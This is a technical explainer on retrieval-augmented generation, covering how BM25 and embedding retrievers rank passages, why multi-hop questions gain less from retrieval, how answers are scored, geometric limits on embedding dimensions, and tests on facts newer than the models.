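# Retrieval-augmented generation on current and multi-hop questions: what it adds and where the retriever limits it

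## How retrieval-augmented generation answers a question

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for answering questions using a language model and a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web. A search component, the retriever, ranks passages from the collection by how relevant they seem to the question. The language model, called the reader, then receives the top-ranked passages along with the question and writes the answer.

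Without retrieval, a language model can answer only from what it learned in training. The share of questions it gets right this way is its closed-book accuracy. Its memory lacks recent facts, meaning those that appeared or changed after its training data ended, unless the developer trains it further. Adding a page to the document collection that RAG searches takes much less work. How much this helps depends on the question. A single-hop question needs one fact from one passage, while a multi-hop question needs two or more facts combined, usually from different passages. RAG tends to help less with multi-hop questions, in good part because of how retrievers work.

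Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They connected a 400-million-parameter generator to an index of Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, the system scored 44.5%. The best model without retrieval in their comparison had 11 billion parameters and scored 36.6%.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" also reports a small test of whether retrieval can keep a model up to date without retraining. The test covered 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. The same model answered questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date. With the matching index, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. It named only 12% of the 2016 leaders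 with the 2018 index, and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. Since the model stayed the same, the change in documents caused the difference. The questions were easy, as each needed only one fact and followed a fixed template, but about three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index.

### From documents to an answer

The simplest form of RAG is one-pass retrieval, a single search with the original question followed by the answer. It runs as follows.

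1. The system splits every document into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 words, which gave 21 million of them.
2. It indexes the passages, that is, stores them in a form that allows fast search. This happens once, before any question arrives.
3. When a question comes in, the retriever scores the passages against it.
4. The retriever hands over the top-k passages, the k with the highest scores. Five or ten is a common choice, though some systems pass on far more.
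5. The reader takes in the question and these passages and generates an answer.

*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure with two equations, C = R(q; K) and a = G(q, C). The retriever R uses the question q to select passages C from the collection K, and the reader G produces the answer a from q and C. Because the reader has access only to the passages in C, it must supply any missing information from memory or do without it.

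The generator can sometimes answer from memory when retrieval fails. On Natural Questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. Their generator processed each passage separately, and the system then added up the probabilities of each possible answer, giving more weight to passages that the retriever had scored highly. In the version that Wei and colleagues describe, all the passages form a single context, so the generator can connect facts from different passages.

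### How a retriever ranks passages

BM25, a scoring formula that grew out of research in the 1970s and 1980s and is still in wide use, looks at the words that a passage shares with the query. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, give this version of it:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{i}\log\left(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f_i}{f_i+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

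The sum runs over the words of the query. N is the number of passages in the collection, n_i is the number of passages that contain word i, and f_i is the number of times word i occurs in passage d. |d| is the length of passage d, and avgdl is the average passage length.

The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a collection of 21 million passages, a word that occurs in half of them gets a weight of 0.69, and one that occurs in only 20 gets 13.8, about twenty times as much. The fraction on the right increases each time the word is repeated in a passage, but by less each time. With k_1 at 0.9 and a passage of average length, the fraction is 0.53 for one occurrence, 0.77 for three and 0.92 for ten. The constant b sets how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages.

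An embedding retriever compares vectors computed from texts rather than the words themselves. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) trained two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages, that each turn a text into a vector of 768 numbers. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors, which is high when they are long and point the same way. The researchers used questions paired with a passage that answers them, and trained the networks to score the right passage above wrong ones. To make the task harder, they included wrong passages that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance. Computing them took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors and building the index took another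 8.5 hours, whereas building a BM25 index took about half an hour.

The two kinds of retriever can return completely different passages. For the question "What is the body of water between England and Ireland?", Karpukhin and colleagues found that BM25 ranked a passage about the governing body British Cycling first. The passage repeats "England" and "Ireland" several times but has nothing to do with water. Their embedding retriever returned a passage from the article on the Irish Sea. They suggest that this is because "body of water" lies close to words such as "sea" and "channel".

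BM25 can do better than an embedding retriever when a question contains a rare name. For a question about who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, BM25 matched the unusual name and found a passage that credits the actor Paul Kaye. The embedding retriever returned the biography of a Norwegian actor who had played Thor Heyerdahl.

### One search or two

The question about England and Ireland is single-hop, and one-pass retrieval suits it. The embedding retriever returns the Irish Sea passage among the top k, and the reader uses it to answer "the Irish Sea". The question describes what the right passage is about, so a good retriever can find it.

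Wei and colleagues give a harder example, "Who married the publisher of The North Star?" Frederick Douglass published *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper, and Helen Pitts Douglass was his second wife. His first wife, Anna Murray, would be an equally fair answer. Suppose that one passage in the collection covers the newspaper and another covers the marriage to Pitts. The newspaper passage should rank well because it shares a distinctive name with the question. The marriage passage may say only that Helen Pitts married Frederick Douglass, which shares little with the question beyond the word "married", so BM25 gives it a score near zero. An embedding retriever has a similar difficulty, because the passage doesn't mention the newspaper and little else distinguishes it from many thousands of other passages about marriages.

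The missing information is the name Frederick Douglass. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) calls such a link a bridge entity, meaning the person, place or thing found at one hop that the system must know before it can look up the next. Once the system has the name, the search "Who married Frederick Douglass?" is as easy as a single-hop question. One-pass retrieval never makes that search. It can still succeed if a single biographical passage happens to mention both the newspaper and the marriage, or if the reader remembers the missing fact. Otherwise the reader must guess or abstain (reply that it does not know).

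Step-by-step search, which alternates searching and reasoning, can use the name as soon as it turns up, but it can also pick up the wrong name. In Wei and colleagues' example, it picks William Cooper Nell, who wrote for *The North Star* but did not publish it, and the rest of the search is about Nell's marriage, even though the collection contains both passages it needs.

### Three older test sets

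Studies of multi-hop RAG often use three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues built one of them, HotpotQA, by showing crowd workers pairs of related paragraphs and asking them to write questions that need both. The set has 112,779 questions. In one setting, the reader model receives the two needed paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which are passages that look relevant but do not help. In the other, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

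*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of 192,606 questions generated from templates using Wikipedia text and the structured database Wikidata. About 30% of them are plain comparisons such as "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?" These count as multi-hop, but the question names both people, so a single search has a fair chance of finding both passages. An average score on the whole set therefore mixes questions that require finding an unnamed bridge entity with questions that do not.

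MuSiQue is the most demanding of the three. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) built about 25,000 questions of two to four hops by chaining single-hop questions from five earlier datasets. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins a question about the first president, Sam Nujoma, to one about his successor. The dataset was designed to block shortcuts found in HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question asks about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known. The supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. To prevent this, *MuSiQue* dropped links where a trained model could answer the later question with the earlier answer blanked out. Just over half of the 2,417 answerable validation questions still have only two hops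 (1,252), while 760 have three and 405 have four, according to *ConRAG* (2026), a recent paper on multi-hop questions.

All three sets are several years old, and current models have very probably trained on the same Wikipedia articles. A model may therefore answer correctly without using the retrieved passages, so careful studies also report closed-book accuracy, meaning accuracy without retrieval. The sets are also of little use for measuring performance on recent facts.

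### Measuring the evidence

Each question in these datasets is labeled with the passages needed to answer it, called the gold evidence. Recall is the share of these passages that the retriever returns. A search that finds the passage on *The North Star* but misses the one on the marriage has a recall of 50%, but the question can't be answered from that passage alone.

Karpukhin and colleagues report a looser measure, top-k retrieval accuracy, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. For single-hop questions, this is close to recall. For multi-hop questions, it can overstate the retriever's performance, since a passage may contain the name Helen Pitts Douglass but nothing that connects her to a newspaper.

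*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficient context as retrieved text with enough information to support a plausible answer to the question. The text must also contain the connections needed to reach that answer. A passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother, for example, does not establish where Bob was born. Text can be judged sufficient without knowing the correct answer, and it can be sufficient even if it is wrong. An outdated page that names a former minister as the current one can be sufficient context for a question about who holds the post, and lead the reader to a wrong answer.

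### Measuring the answer

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer after minor clean-up, such as lowercasing and removing articles and punctuation. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Both penalise wordy answers. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the reference is "Sweden", and the reply "The country is Sweden" earns an F1 of 0.40 and fails exact match. Many recent studies therefore measure graded accuracy, in which a second language model compares each answer with the reference and marks it correct or incorrect.

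Scores depend heavily on the measure used. In *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG*, Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo (2026) used several measures to score the same answers from the open model Llama 3.3 70B to 500 questions from each test set. One of them, graded accuracy, accepts close string matches and uses a language model to judge only the remaining answers.

| Test set | Graded accuracy (%) | Token F1 (%) | Exact match (%) |
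|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 78.0 | 67.9 | 56.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 48.8 | 43.0 | 36.8 |
| MuSiQue | 35.2 | 26.9 | 18.6 |

Exact-match scores are about a quarter lower than graded scores on HotpotQA and nearly half lower on MuSiQue, so no fixed correction converts one into the other. The gap can be much wider. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the model Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% on HotpotQA by exact match and 89.0% by one language-model judge. They also had people label 1,288 answers, and the correlation with those labels was only 0.22 for exact match and 0.85 for the best judge.

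Whether extra passages appear to help or harm can depend on how answers are scored. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reports both exact match and graded accuracy for 171,228 answers. As the number of retrieved passages (k) grew, the answers became longer and exact match gradually fell, even in the condition where graded accuracy rose.

Judges also differ in strictness, so graded scores from different studies may not be directly comparable. Ho and colleagues had three judges grade the same Mistral 7B answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, and the scores were 65.7%, 56.7% and 46.7%.

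## What the arithmetic of retrieval predicts

Simple algebra relates the quality of the retrieved passages to the accuracy RAG can add, and gives a reason to expect smaller gains on multi-hop questions.

### The gain and its limit

Let s be the share of questions for which the retriever returns sufficient context. On these questions the reader has accuracy a_1 with RAG and c_1 closed-book. On the remaining questions it has accuracy a_0 with RAG and c_0 closed-book. Averaging over all questions and subtracting gives

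$$\text{gain}=s(a_1-c_1)+(1-s)(a_0-c_0)$$

If insufficient passages never help, a_0 is no higher than c_0 and the second term is zero or negative. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, the gain is then at most s(1 − c_1). A better reader can bring the gain closer to this limit, but raising s requires a better retriever or a better collection.

If a model knows none of a set of recent facts and one search finds sufficient context for 90% of the questions, retrieval can raise accuracy by at most 90 percentage points. If the model already answers 30% of a set of multi-hop questions from memory and the search succeeds for half of the rest, the limit falls to 35 points. These numbers are invented, but tests on facts newer than the model come close to the first case because closed-book accuracy on them is low.

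RAG can also lower accuracy. Take another invented reader with c_1 = c_0 = 0.15, a_1 = 0.55 and a_0 = 0.05, so that bad passages lead it to drop some answers it would have got right. Its gain is 0.40s − 0.10(1 − s), or 0.50s − 0.10. RAG helps only when s exceeds 0.2. At s = 0.1 it costs 5 points, and at s = 0.8 it adds 30. In general, when good passages help and bad ones hurt, the break-even share is

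$$s^*=\frac{c_0-a_0}{(a_1-c_1)+(c_0-a_0)}$$

A model that answers more questions correctly without retrieval may need a better retriever before RAG improves its accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy without retrieval is 0.45, whether or not the retriever would find the needed evidence (c_1 = c_0 = 0.45). If its accuracy with RAG is 0.75 when the retriever finds that evidence (a_1) and 0.25 when it doesn't (a_0), RAG breaks even when the retriever succeeds on 40% of questions.

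Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the gain from retrieval on each question. They ran the open model Falcon3-10B with and without BM25 passages on 3,600 questions from each of three datasets. The average gain was positive on all three, but more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions had a negative gain. The researchers scored answers by their closeness in meaning to the reference, so a negative gain can reflect slightly worse wording rather than a right answer becoming wrong. When they tried to predict which questions would benefit, predictors that used only the question and word statistics from the collection failed. The best predictors also used the retrieved passages and the model's answers, as one would expect if the gain depends heavily on whether a particular search succeeded.

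The gain formula is true by definition, as long as both runs use the same questions and grading. The limit s(1 − c_1) depends on the assumption that insufficient passages never help. One can test this by comparing a_0 with c_0 on the questions with insufficient context. If a_0 is higher, the limit does not apply. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. They attribute most of this to memory, but some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that the models could answer closed-book, so the limit is only approximate.

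Closed-book accuracy can also understate how many questions a model could answer correctly without passages. In the same study, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 100% of questions without passages and on 18.6% with them. Its closed-book accuracy was therefore zero, and part of its measured gain may come from abstaining less often.

### How hops compound

A multi-hop question has sufficient context only if the retrieved passages cover every hop. Suppose the retriever finds each needed passage with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It then finds both passages for a two-hop question 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and all four for a four-hop question 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The table applies these percentages to the invented reader with a closed-book accuracy of 15%.

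| Passages needed | All found (%) | Limit on the gain (points) | Gain of the invented reader (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 68 | 30 |
| 2 | 64 | 54 | 22 |
| 3 | 51 | 44 | 16 |
| 4 | 41 | 35 | 10 |

The gain falls by two thirds between one hop and four, although the retriever is equally good at finding each passage and the reader is equally good at using them. To find all four passages 80% of the time, the retriever would have to find each one about 95% of the time. With a real reader, the gain would probably fall more than the table shows, because combining four facts is harder than repeating one.

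Independence is a poor assumption for questions with a bridge entity. In step-by-step search, the query for the marriage passage depends on having found the publisher of *The North Star*. Suppose the system finds the newspaper passage 80% of the time, then finds the marriage passage 80% of the time if it has the right name but only 10% of the time if it does not. It finds both passages for 64% of questions. Its recall is 80% for the newspaper passage and 66% for the marriage passage, so assuming independence would give 53%, which is too low. One-pass retrieval is likely to find the newspaper passage far more often than the marriage passage, so using one probability for both hops makes little sense.

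Average recall therefore doesn't determine how often a retriever finds all the evidence a question needs. If a retriever returns 80% of the needed passages on four-hop questions, it may find all four for as many as 80% of the questions and none for the rest, or all four for as few as 20% and three for the rest. Evaluations should therefore measure the share of questions for which the retriever finds all the gold evidence. If that share differs clearly from the product of the recalls for each hop, the model that treats hops as independent does not apply. Error analyses that record which hops' facts were present can supply both the share and the product.

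Recall is not a safe substitute for s, because even complete gold evidence may not count as sufficient context. Joren and colleagues used a language model to judge sufficiency, and it rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions they sampled. Retrieval errors can't explain this result, because MuSiQue supplies 20 passages with each question, including the needed ones. The model may have applied a stricter standard than the dataset's makers, or the passages may leave some links unstated.

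A model can sometimes supply from memory a fact that retrieval missed. In one example from Joren and colleagues, the question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages listed actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to remember the role. If a model remembers each missing fact with probability 0.3, the success rate for one hop rises from 80% with retrieval alone to 86%, and the rate for four hops rises from 41% to 55%. Partial evidence can also make a correct guess more likely, especially on yes-or-no questions. Memory helps little with a chain of recent facts, so retrieval limits accuracy much more strictly there.

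### The geometric limit on embedding retrievers

An embedding retriever may face a separate limit from the number of dimensions in its vectors. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued that a retriever using vectors of a fixed dimension cannot return every combination of documents.

Their theorem concerns n documents and queries, each represented by a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. For every possible set of k documents, there must be a query that ranks exactly those k on top. The lowest score in the set must also exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. This is possible only if

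$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

The proof starts with two different sets of k documents, S and T, a document i that is only in S, and a document j that is only in T. The query for S must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T must do the reverse. Since the vectors for i and j are at most 2 apart, the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives an upper bound on the number of balls, and there must be one for every set of k documents.

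Multi-hop questions need only small sets of passages, so the required dimension is low. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, the formula requires at least 27 dimensions to retrieve any set of four from 21 million Wikipedia passages. Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever has 768. For a million documents, the bound rises to 425 dimensions for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, while the largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096.

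The argument depends on the margin. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, showed that without one, 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents from a collection of any size, so four are enough for any pair. Their construction gives each document its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, t^2k). For k documents with the numbers t_1 to t_k, the polynomial −(t − t_1)²…(t − t_k)² is zero for those documents and negative for all others. The query vector consists of this polynomial's coefficients without the constant term. Its dot product with a document vector therefore differs from the polynomial's value only by a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

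This construction is hard to use in practice. If a million documents have evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, the scores of a chosen document and its neighbor can be within a trillionth of each other, too close for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to separate reliably. Weller and colleagues accept the result without a margin but note that it needs unlimited precision in general.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for a margin of the largest possible order, about 1/(2√k). The required dimension therefore grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection. A later version of the paper by Wang and colleagues gives a matching ceiling on the score gap, about 1/√k in a large collection, so no dimension can produce a gap of 0.2 once k is well above 25.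 The figures of 425 and 3,296 dimensions assume that gap, so they are not targets that a larger embedding could meet.

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit without any text, by letting an optimizer adjust the vectors directly until every pair of documents ranked on top for some query. This worked for up to 36 documents in 10 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. A curve fitted to these results extrapolates to 1.7 million documents in 768 dimensions. But the curve reflects the optimizer more than the geometry. Bangachev and colleagues changed the function that the optimizer minimizes and needed close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. When Wang and colleagues fixed each query vector as the average of its two document vectors, the number of documents grew exponentially with the dimension.

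### The LIMIT test

To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with exactly two correct profiles. All the correct profiles come from a group of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of those pairs. A small version contains only those 46 profiles.

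The table gives recall in the top 2 for the small version and in the top 100 for the full version. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector retriever, which stores a vector for each word or word piece and matches the query's vectors to the document's.

| Retriever | Kind | Top 2 of 46 (%) | Top 100 of 50,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | single vector | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | single vector | 33.7 | 10.0 |
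| Promptriever | single vector | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | multi-vector | 83.5 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | shared words | 97.8 | 93.6 |

The task is easy for a model that can read the profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all 46 profiles and 1,000 queries at once and answered every query correctly. BM25 does well because the queries repeat words from the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced those words with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embedding's fell by 38.9%.

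Dimension is unlikely to explain the very poor single-vector scores. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that five dimensions are enough in principle to represent LIMIT, and the models have at least a thousand. The two versions of LIMIT also provide evidence against this explanation. Both have the same queries and the same correct pairs, yet Qwen3 Embedding's recall in the top 10 falls from 52.3% with 46 profiles to 1.8% with 50,000. The extra profiles add no new pairs to return, only more chances for a wrong profile to score highly by accident. Archish S and colleagues call this drowning. They also saw it on real text, where adding a million web passages to a collection of scientific papers reduced recall in the top 10 by roughly 20%.

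Archish S and colleagues also blame unfamiliar material, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. Training on LIMIT data raised a single-vector model's recall in the top 10 from about 1% to 40%, and a multi-vector model's from 40% to 98%. Weller and colleagues had ruled out this explanation because similar training brought their model to only 2.8%. They trained on likes that never appeared in the test, whereas Archish S and colleagues split the LIMIT data at random, which may explain some of the difference.

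### Testing whether geometry is the obstacle

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested the geometric explanation directly. They kept a retriever's document vectors fixed and used the known answers to compute, for each query, a vector that ranks the right documents as high as possible. If even this vector ranks them poorly, the geometry may be the problem, but if it ranks them well, the problem is the query encoder, the network that turns the query's text into a vector.

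On nearly all of 20 datasets, the computed vectors reached a recall of at least 95%, even with a small 768-dimensional model. The main exception was a dataset whose queries typically have over 500 relevant documents. The retrievers' own query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. Training did not close the gap on BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that take reasoning to match to documents, where a trained Qwen3 model had a recall of 98% on its training queries but 25% on new ones. Other training methods might do better, but the computed vectors' high recall rules out dimension as the main obstacle for these datasets.

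Wikum and colleagues also proved that good query vectors can be hard to learn even when they exist. They constructed a task that a small network can solve perfectly, but any method that sees only averages over the training data needs exponentially many steps to learn it. The task is artificial, and a method that looks at individual examples can solve it quickly.

Geometry can still limit other kinds of search. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed queries and documents for which single vectors must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above the rest, while multi-vector embeddings can be much smaller. Since about 2k dimensions are enough when each query has at most k relevant documents, such cases must involve very large sets of relevant documents, unlike questions that need only two to four passages.

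For multi-hop questions, a missing bridge entity is a more likely obstacle than the geometric limit. A vector close to both the newspaper passage and the marriage passage may well exist, but the query encoder would need the publisher's name to produce it. A missing bridge entity also makes a system keep returning only one of the required documents, so this symptom is not a reliable sign of the geometric limit, although it is described as a clear one in a quotation in VentureBeat's coverage of the work by Weller and colleagues. Searching again with the name filled in helps to tell the two causes apart. If "Who married Frederick Douglass?" brings up the marriage passage, the first search lacked the name.

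## Tests on facts newer than the models

Several research groups have tested how much retrieval adds when models can't answer from memory, using facts that appeared after the models' training data ended. In these tests, retrieval greatly raises accuracy on single-hop questions. On multi-hop questions, the gain ranges from nothing to over 70 points, depending largely on how the questions combine their facts and how often the system is allowed to search.

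### How memory distorts older tests

Contamination, the overlap between a test and a model's training data, makes retrieval look less useful than it is. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three Qwen models on the same questions about films and sports from CRAG, a benchmark for question-answering assistants. The questions date from March 2024. The table gives the models' closed-book accuracy, meaning their accuracy with no passages, in percent.

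| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sports | Films, fast-changing facts | Sports, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 16.2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 23.8 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 22.3 | 27.4 |

The newest model has fewer than half as many parameters as the others, so size does not explain its lead. When asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021) and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). If a RAG system scored 50% on the sports questions with each of these models as its reader, its measured gain would be 34 points with the oldest and 17 with the newest, even though the retriever is the same.

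Lin and colleagues argue that general ability improved too little to account for the difference, because the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, rose by only 6.7%. This comparison is weak because LMArena ratings, like chess ratings, have no meaningful zero. The rise of 84 points corresponds to winning about 62% of votes against the oldest model. Accuracy on fast-changing sports questions is better evidence. It rose sevenfold, while accuracy on sports questions overall doubled, as one would expect if later training data supplied the answers.

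*LiveSearchBench* (2025) reports a related problem with six older test sets, including HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. It compares one attempt with search to k attempts without search, counting a question as solved if any attempt is right. On the multi-hop sets, the attempts without search often solved more questions when k was large. Lucky guesses are likely with many attempts, so this result overstates the models' stored knowledge.

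Updating the answers to a fixed set of questions solves only part of the problem. FreshQA has 600 fixed questions, and its makers revise the reference answers as the world changes. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on FreshQA without internet access. The model scored 74.3% overall and still scored 46.8% on the questions whose answers change fastest. It scored 20.5% on new questions about events of November and December 2025.

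### New questions from dated copies of Wikidata

Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil) for the location of a machine learning conference. Anyone can download dated copies of the whole database. The new triples are those in a later copy but not in an earlier one. A new triple is an update if the earlier copy had a different object for the same subject and relation, and an addition if it had none.

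A program can turn each new triple into a question, such as "In which country will the ICLR 2026 conference be held?" If the earlier copy was made when a model's training data ends or later, the model should not have seen the answer. Joining triples, so that the object of one is the subject of the next, produces multi-hop questions. When newer models come out, researchers can repeat the procedure with newer copies.

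The facts in such a test must have changed after the models' training cutoffs. *BlindToChange* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice that something has changed, uses 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office dated in Wikidata between February and June 2026. The period starts in February because the latest training cutoff among the tested models was January 2026. Some questions ask for a shortlist of suitable people without naming the person who has died or left office. The test keeps such a question for a given model only if the model, with search turned off, recommends that person in each of three replies. This directly checks that the model's memory predates the change.

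A model may already know the answer even when a fact or question is dated after its training data. A fact may enter Wikidata years after it became true, as *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges about its own data. A new question can also rest on old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of automated fact-checking, gives the example of a claim about Barron Trump and the Senate in 2028. A model can refute it from his birth year, 2006, and the minimum age for senators, 30.

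Some answers are easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, and several models without internet access correctly inferred that it was the CIA. Tests on new facts therefore still need to report closed-book accuracy.

### Stable, changed and new facts

Tang and colleagues compared copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024 to classify facts as stable, changed or new. Stable facts are the same in all three copies, and changed facts existed in 2021 but have since been updated. New facts first appeared after January 2024, and also had to be in the May 2024 version of a relevant Wikipedia page but not in the earlier versions. All the questions start from facts about people.

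The researchers joined up to three facts to make multi-hop questions. They filled in templates and had GPT-4o-mini reword the results, which produced 10,264 questions in all. Four researchers checked 180 of them and gave the reference answers average accuracy scores of 91–95%. The wording remained somewhat artificial, as in "Which entity does the country of citizenship of Ksenija Zadorina follow?" The answer is the Soviet Union, because Zadorina is a Russian citizen and Wikidata lists Russia as following the Soviet Union.

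The readers were two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They received the top 15 passages, each up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, from a collection of about 15,000 Wikipedia pages. Every page contained evidence for some question, which makes the search easier than usual. The retrievers were BM25 and Contriever, which uses embeddings. In another condition, the models received only the gold evidence, short sentences from the right pages. The table gives Llama's exact-match scores in percent. "Larger" means the researchers added 370,000 random Wikipedia articles to the collection.

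| Passages | Stable, single-hop | Stable, multi-hop | Changed, single-hop | Changed, multi-hop | New, single-hop | New, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 22.2 | 7.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| BM25 | 59.4 | 14.4 | 36.1 | 13.9 | 44.9 | 15.5 |
| BM25, larger | 51.8 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 15.7 |
| Contriever | 77.9 | 19.4 | 49.0 | 17.9 | 72.7 | 21.4 |
| Contriever, larger | 68.9 | 16.5 | 44.3 | 14.4 | 64.9 | 18.7 |
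| Gold evidence | 86.9 | 56.4 | 75.2 | 60.3 | 83.5 | 51.3 |

With Contriever, accuracy on new single-hop facts rose by 62 points, from 10.8% to 72.7%. On new multi-hop questions it rose by only 3.5 points, from 17.9% to 21.4%. Mistral improved by similar amounts, from 10.0% to 71.9% on single-hop questions and from 18.9% to 23.6% on multi-hop ones.

Comparing these scores with the gold-evidence scores helps separate the reader's errors from the retriever's. Llama answered only about half of the new multi-hop questions even with the gold evidence, so the reader is a serious limit. But the gold evidence still raised accuracy by 33 points, while Contriever's passages raised it by about a tenth as much. On new single-hop questions, Contriever's passages produced 85% of the gain from gold evidence.

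Most of the shortfall on multi-hop questions therefore comes from what the retriever passes to the reader. Missing evidence is probably only part of the cause, because the gold evidence is a few clean sentences while the retrieved text is 15 longer passages. Llama may sometimes have received every fact it needed and failed to pick them out. Measuring recall would help to settle this, but Tang and colleagues do not report it.

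On stable multi-hop questions, retrieval lowered accuracy from 22.2% to 19.4% with Contriever and to 14.4% with BM25. Incomplete passages can cause such a loss, as the gain formula shows. On new multi-hop questions, the effect depended on the retriever. BM25 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points for each reader, while Contriever raised it by 3.5 points for Llama and 4.7 for Mistral. The study's text describes a loss in one place and a gain in another.

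Without passages, the models did better on new multi-hop questions than on new single-hop ones. Tang and colleagues do not explain why. Judging from the question about Zadorina, many chains may end at a country or another well-known answer, which a model can guess without knowing the person. If so, the multi-hop scores partly measure guessing, and the models know even less about the new facts than 17.9% suggests.

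Another result supports the method of dating facts. Tang and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy on stable facts was higher when the Wikipedia page had more views, presumably because popular subjects appear more often in training data. For changed and new facts, they found little connection between page views and accuracy, as expected if the models had not seen those facts.

Changed facts were harder than new ones, partly because a model can give the old answer instead of the current one. With Contriever, Llama scored 49.0% on single-hop questions about changed facts, or 72.7% if outdated answers also counted as correct. Even a current page often mentions the old answer. Ashley Neal's page, for instance, gives his current occupations as driving instructor and YouTuber but also describes him as a former footballer.

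### More passages, a larger collection and more training

Tang and colleagues also varied the number of Contriever passages. Accuracy on stable, changed and new facts rose at first, but it levelled off beyond 15 passages and then began to decline. So using more passages didn't make up for a poor ranking.

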